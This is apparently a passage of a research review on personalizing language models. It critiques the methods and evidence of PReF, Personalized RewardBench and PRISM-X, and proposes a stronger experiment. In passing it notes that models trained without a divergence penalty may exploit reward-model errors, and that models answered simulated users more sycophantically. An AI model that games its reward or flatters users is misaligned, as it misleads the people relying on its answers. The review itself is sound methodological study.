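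Kim and colleagues matched the grading to the labelling to keep the standard consistent, so the two graders aren't independent. Both reflect a GPT model's prediction of what a construction consultant would like, and a real consultant might disagree with both.

The Attributes data is circular in another way, because each user's taste is almost exactly the kind of weighted sum that PReF assumes. Seven dimensions are enough to describe all 84 users, and PReF used eight. None of the users wants formality only in long answers, prefers a moderate length or changes their mind. Even the users held out for testing are just new combinations of the same traits, since each trait belongs to 12 of the 84 users. PReF's accuracy on this data is good evidence that it can recover a weighted sum from a few answers, but not that people's preferences are weighted sums or that they stay the same.

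Simulated users also seem to be more consistent than people. On Perspective, a reward model with eight billion parameters predicted over 85% of the personas' choices. In the small repeat test with real people, no method could have predicted more than 80%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different kinds of pairs, but the difference is plausible because the model reads the same persona description every time, while a person may be tired or in a hurry.

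### What simulation is good for

Simulated users can provide more data than any real person would. At 25 seconds per comparison, a person would need 53 hours to produce the 7,645 examples that Perspective has on average for each persona. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a reward model trained on only one user's answers needs more than 500 of them to perform well. Giving that many answers would take each volunteer about three and a half hours, so this would have been very hard to measure with real users.

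Simulation also allows controlled comparisons, because rival methods can be tested on the same users and the experimenter knows what those users want. The experimenter could also design users who break the assumptions. One might want formality only in emails, another might prefer answers of about 150 words, and a third might reverse a preference halfway through. Comparing a method's errors on these users with its errors on ordinary ones would show how much each assumption matters.

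*APM* (2026) links users' attributes to style preferences at random to control for stereotypes. Without this control, a model may predict that a retired teacher likes formal answers without learning anything from her behaviour, and a judge with the same stereotype will reward the prediction. Long, polite and cautious answers can also score well with a judge whoever the user is. When the links are random, gardeners might want terse answers and cyclists might want jokes, so a model has to learn the preferences from the conversation history. The drawback is that some real tastes do go with a person's background, and this test doesn't reward a method for predicting them from it.

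More realistic profiles are another possible improvement. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, extracted profiles from two million posts on the social network Bluesky and used them to create training data. Models trained with these profiles predicted real users' tastes better than models trained with invented personas in 13 of 15 comparisons on recommendation tasks. But the profiles didn't help predict choices in PRISM, which Li and colleagues attribute to detail lost when they converted the profiles to PRISM's fixed categories.

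### Judges and reference texts

Many studies have a language model read a user's profile and judge which answer is better. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), such judges agreed with people 89% of the time on ordinary benchmark prompts. Agreement was lower on a small set of prompts rewritten for particular users, where longer answers also made the task harder for the human annotators. A judge's agreement with people on general quality is therefore weak evidence that it can pick the answer that suits a particular user.

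Human judges who aren't the user have a similar problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators voted on which of a user's attributes were relevant to a request. Five language models then wrote answers using those attributes, and the annotators compared them with generic answers. Personalization helped only marginally and made some open-source models' answers worse. This result is a warning about automatic judges that favour personalized text, but at least two of the three annotators were not the user.

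A reference text that the user wrote does come from the right person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* defends word overlap with such a text as a measure of style, because measures that compare meanings miss the details that distinguish one writer from another. But word overlap can give a false statement a higher score than a true one. If the reference is "Vaccines train the immune system," ROUGE-L, which depends on word order, gives "Vaccines damage the immune system" 0.80 and "The immune system learns from vaccines" only 0.55. People may also want to read something very different from what they write. The immunologist might write terse notes and still want a full explanation.

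One could instead measure how much a user edits a draft. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes a framework meant to minimize the effort of editing, and the criticism that its participants only edit summaries and never write their own. A person may also leave a mediocre sentence alone because editing takes work, whereas a simulated editor doesn't get tired and may correct everything.

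### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two answers meets a particular user's needs. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a *rubric*, a list of things that user wants the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. The benchmark labels the answer that follows the rubric as "chosen", but the users didn't choose between the answers.

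The most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash itself, identified the chosen answer 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. When it also saw the rubric, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, so the pairs aren't ambiguous.

The models in the main test received no information about the user, so their accuracy must reflect some general difference between the answers. Ma and colleagues explain that personal rubrics partly overlap with what makes any answer good. Their annotators' ratings support this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rejected answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

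Adding the user's history to the input made standard reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a predicted rubric, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it. Versions of VPL and PAL that read a user profile averaged 67% and 55%, while an ordinary three-billion-parameter reward model without a profile averaged 70%. This isn't a fair test of VPL and PAL as designed, because the benchmark has one question per user and no past choices to learn from.

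#### Does accuracy predict better answers?

Ma and colleagues used six reward models to guide a language model with half a billion parameters. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers in one test and supplied the reward for further training in the other. A larger language model then scored the results against the users' rubrics. Without guidance, the small model averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score after training |
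|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best answers, but the least accurate one came a close second in both tests. The *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training.

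Six models are far too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a language model. With six models, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.26 or more about a third of the time, and 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Leaving out the smallest model would raise the first correlation to 0.70, so a single model largely determines the result. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on many pairs, but that doesn't make up for having so few models. The benchmark did predict performance better than an earlier one built from PRISM and another dataset, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

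Ma and colleagues also set the penalty for departing from the original model to zero during training, which makes it easy for the language model to exploit errors in the reward model. This may be why training with two of the reward models made the language model worse.

### PReF's volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues asked real users to judge new answers. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts in a web app, with two answers to each, and could pick one or neither. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the volunteer's choices to estimate their preference weights. The other 15 prompts were random, and for each one the volunteer compared a standard GPT-4o answer with a personalized one. The volunteers didn't know the task had two parts.

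PReF had learned the reward dimensions entirely from GPT-4o's simulated choices in the Attributes data. To write a personalized answer, GPT-4o revised its standard answer many times, each time with traits drawn at random from the same seven pairs. PReF then picked the revision that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. This is a form of best-of-N, so the study didn't test token-by-token steering.

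The personalized answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is encouraging because the dimensions that worked for simulated users also worked for real people after only 15 choices.

The interval also suggests that chance doesn't fully explain why some volunteers strongly preferred the personalized answers and others hardly did. If all 420 judgments had been independent with the same chance of a win, the interval would have been about half as wide. If the researchers calculated it from each person's win rate, those rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, while chance alone would produce about 12. (The paper's breakdown of win rates covers 25 participants, not 28, and doesn't explain the difference.)

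A more serious weakness is that the study can't separate personalization from general improvement. Every personalized answer was a revision selected from a large pool, while the standard answer was a first attempt. If most volunteers liked confident, engaging answers, PReF could have won by giving everyone the same style. Shenfeld and colleagues could have checked this by showing each volunteer the revisions that scored highest under someone else's weights as well.

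The study also took place in a single session, with short answers to prompts that the volunteers hadn't written. It doesn't show whether the weights would still work a month later, on longer tasks or in someone's own work, or whether people would grow tired of the style. The volunteers never said what they wanted, so the study didn't compare the weights with putting those wishes in a prompt.

### Testing personalization two years later

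For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries in September 2025 to judge models adapted to the preferences they had given in 2023. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model with eight billion parameters. The second was the same model fine-tuned on all the participants' choices, and the third also learned a representation of each person. The fourth received information about the participant in its prompt, either demographics alone or demographics with a summary of their past preferences.

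| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Rating compared with the standard model, out of 100 | Length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with individual representations | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Standard | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Personalized by prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but most of the gain came from the pooled data. Learning about the individual added only 1.5 points to the rating. Like PReF, PRISM-X gives each person a vector of weights on a set of shared components, but it feeds the weighted sum into the model ahead of the prompt instead of steering decoding. Methods like PReF may therefore also gain little from learning individual weights, although Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have adapted to the participants'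 usual topics.

Prompting may work better than these results suggest. An additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the difference in length between the prompted and fine-tuned models' answers would account for most of the difference in their popularity. Kirk and colleagues also used fairly small models and didn't optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

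#### How well simulated participants matched

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and written description of what they wanted from a model. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

The models' average popularity was almost the same with simulated and real participants (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98). But GPT-4o correctly predicted a participant's favourite model only 40% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32% of the time after holding its own. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and always choosing the most popular model would be right roughly a third of the time. By comparison, participants ranked their highest-rated model first 69% of the time.

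These results explain how a simulation can look accurate and still be a poor test of personalization. A simulator can reproduce the average ranking without capturing the differences between individuals that a personalized method has to capture.

The order of the models also influenced GPT-4o's rankings far too much. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Presenting pairs in both orders, as in PReF, should prevent much of this bias.

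A different order wouldn't make the conversations more realistic, however. The simulated users wrote polished prose, avoided subjects such as abortion and often flattered the assistant. On a 10-point scale, their sycophancy averaged 3.4, compared with 1.2 for real users. The models' answers to them were also more sycophantic and more opinionated. A test with simulated users may therefore measure answers that real users would never receive. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulators exist. A newer one would still need the same comparison with real people before anyone relied on it.

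### A stronger test

A better experiment would start with questions that participants had recently asked an assistant. In the first session, participants would compare answers to half of their questions and write down what they want from a model. The researchers would then fit the weights and generate answers to the other half. A few weeks later, the participants would return and compare these answers without knowing how each was made.

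All the answers should come from the same frozen model. The steered answer would compete with five others:

| Competing answer | What a win for the steered answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| No personal information | People like the effect of steering |
| Steered with the participants' average weights | The improvement goes beyond a style that most people like |
| Steered with another participant's weights | The weights fit this person in particular |
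| The participant's recorded choices in the prompt | Weights make better use of the choices than the model does by reading them |
| The participant's written wishes in the prompt | The choices convey something that the written wishes don't |

The fourth comparison matters most to an operator, because prompting is much simpler than steering. The test is only fair if the prompt contains all the user comparisons used to fit the weights. The researchers should also spend as much effort on the prompt's wording as on the guidance strength, and tune both on a separate group of people. The answers would need to be about equally long, or length could decide the result, as it may have in PRISM-X.

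In the second session, participants would also judge a few of their original pairs again, to show how consistent they are. Another group could use the assistant for a month between sessions while the researchers record how often people edit its answers or switch the steering off. These records would be useful alongside ratings because people's behaviour can differ from their stated preferences. In PRISM-X, people's behaviour, measured by which model they spoke to first and how much they wrote to each, matched their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time.

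If individual win rates vary as much as they seem to have in PReF's study, detecting a true win rate of 55% would take roughly 200 people, each making 15 judgments per comparison. A study of that size is feasible. At PRISM-X's rate of £12 an hour, paying 200 people for two 52-minute sessions would cost about £4,200, though making all five comparisons would take several times as long. Getting people to return for the second session may be harder. Those who disliked the first session are probably the least likely to come back, so the researchers should check whether dropouts had given lower ratings.
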